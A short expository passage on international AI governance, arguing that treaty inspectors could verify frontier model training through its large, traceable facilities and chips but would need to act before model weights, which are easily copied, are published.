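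Training a frontier model takes a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of traceable chips, so inspectors would at least know where to start looking, much as they would with a chemical plant. Finished weights are harder to track, like a germ culture, because one person can carry them away and make as many copies as they like. Inspectors under a treaty could therefore check how companies train and test their largest models, but they would have to do so before anyone published the weights.
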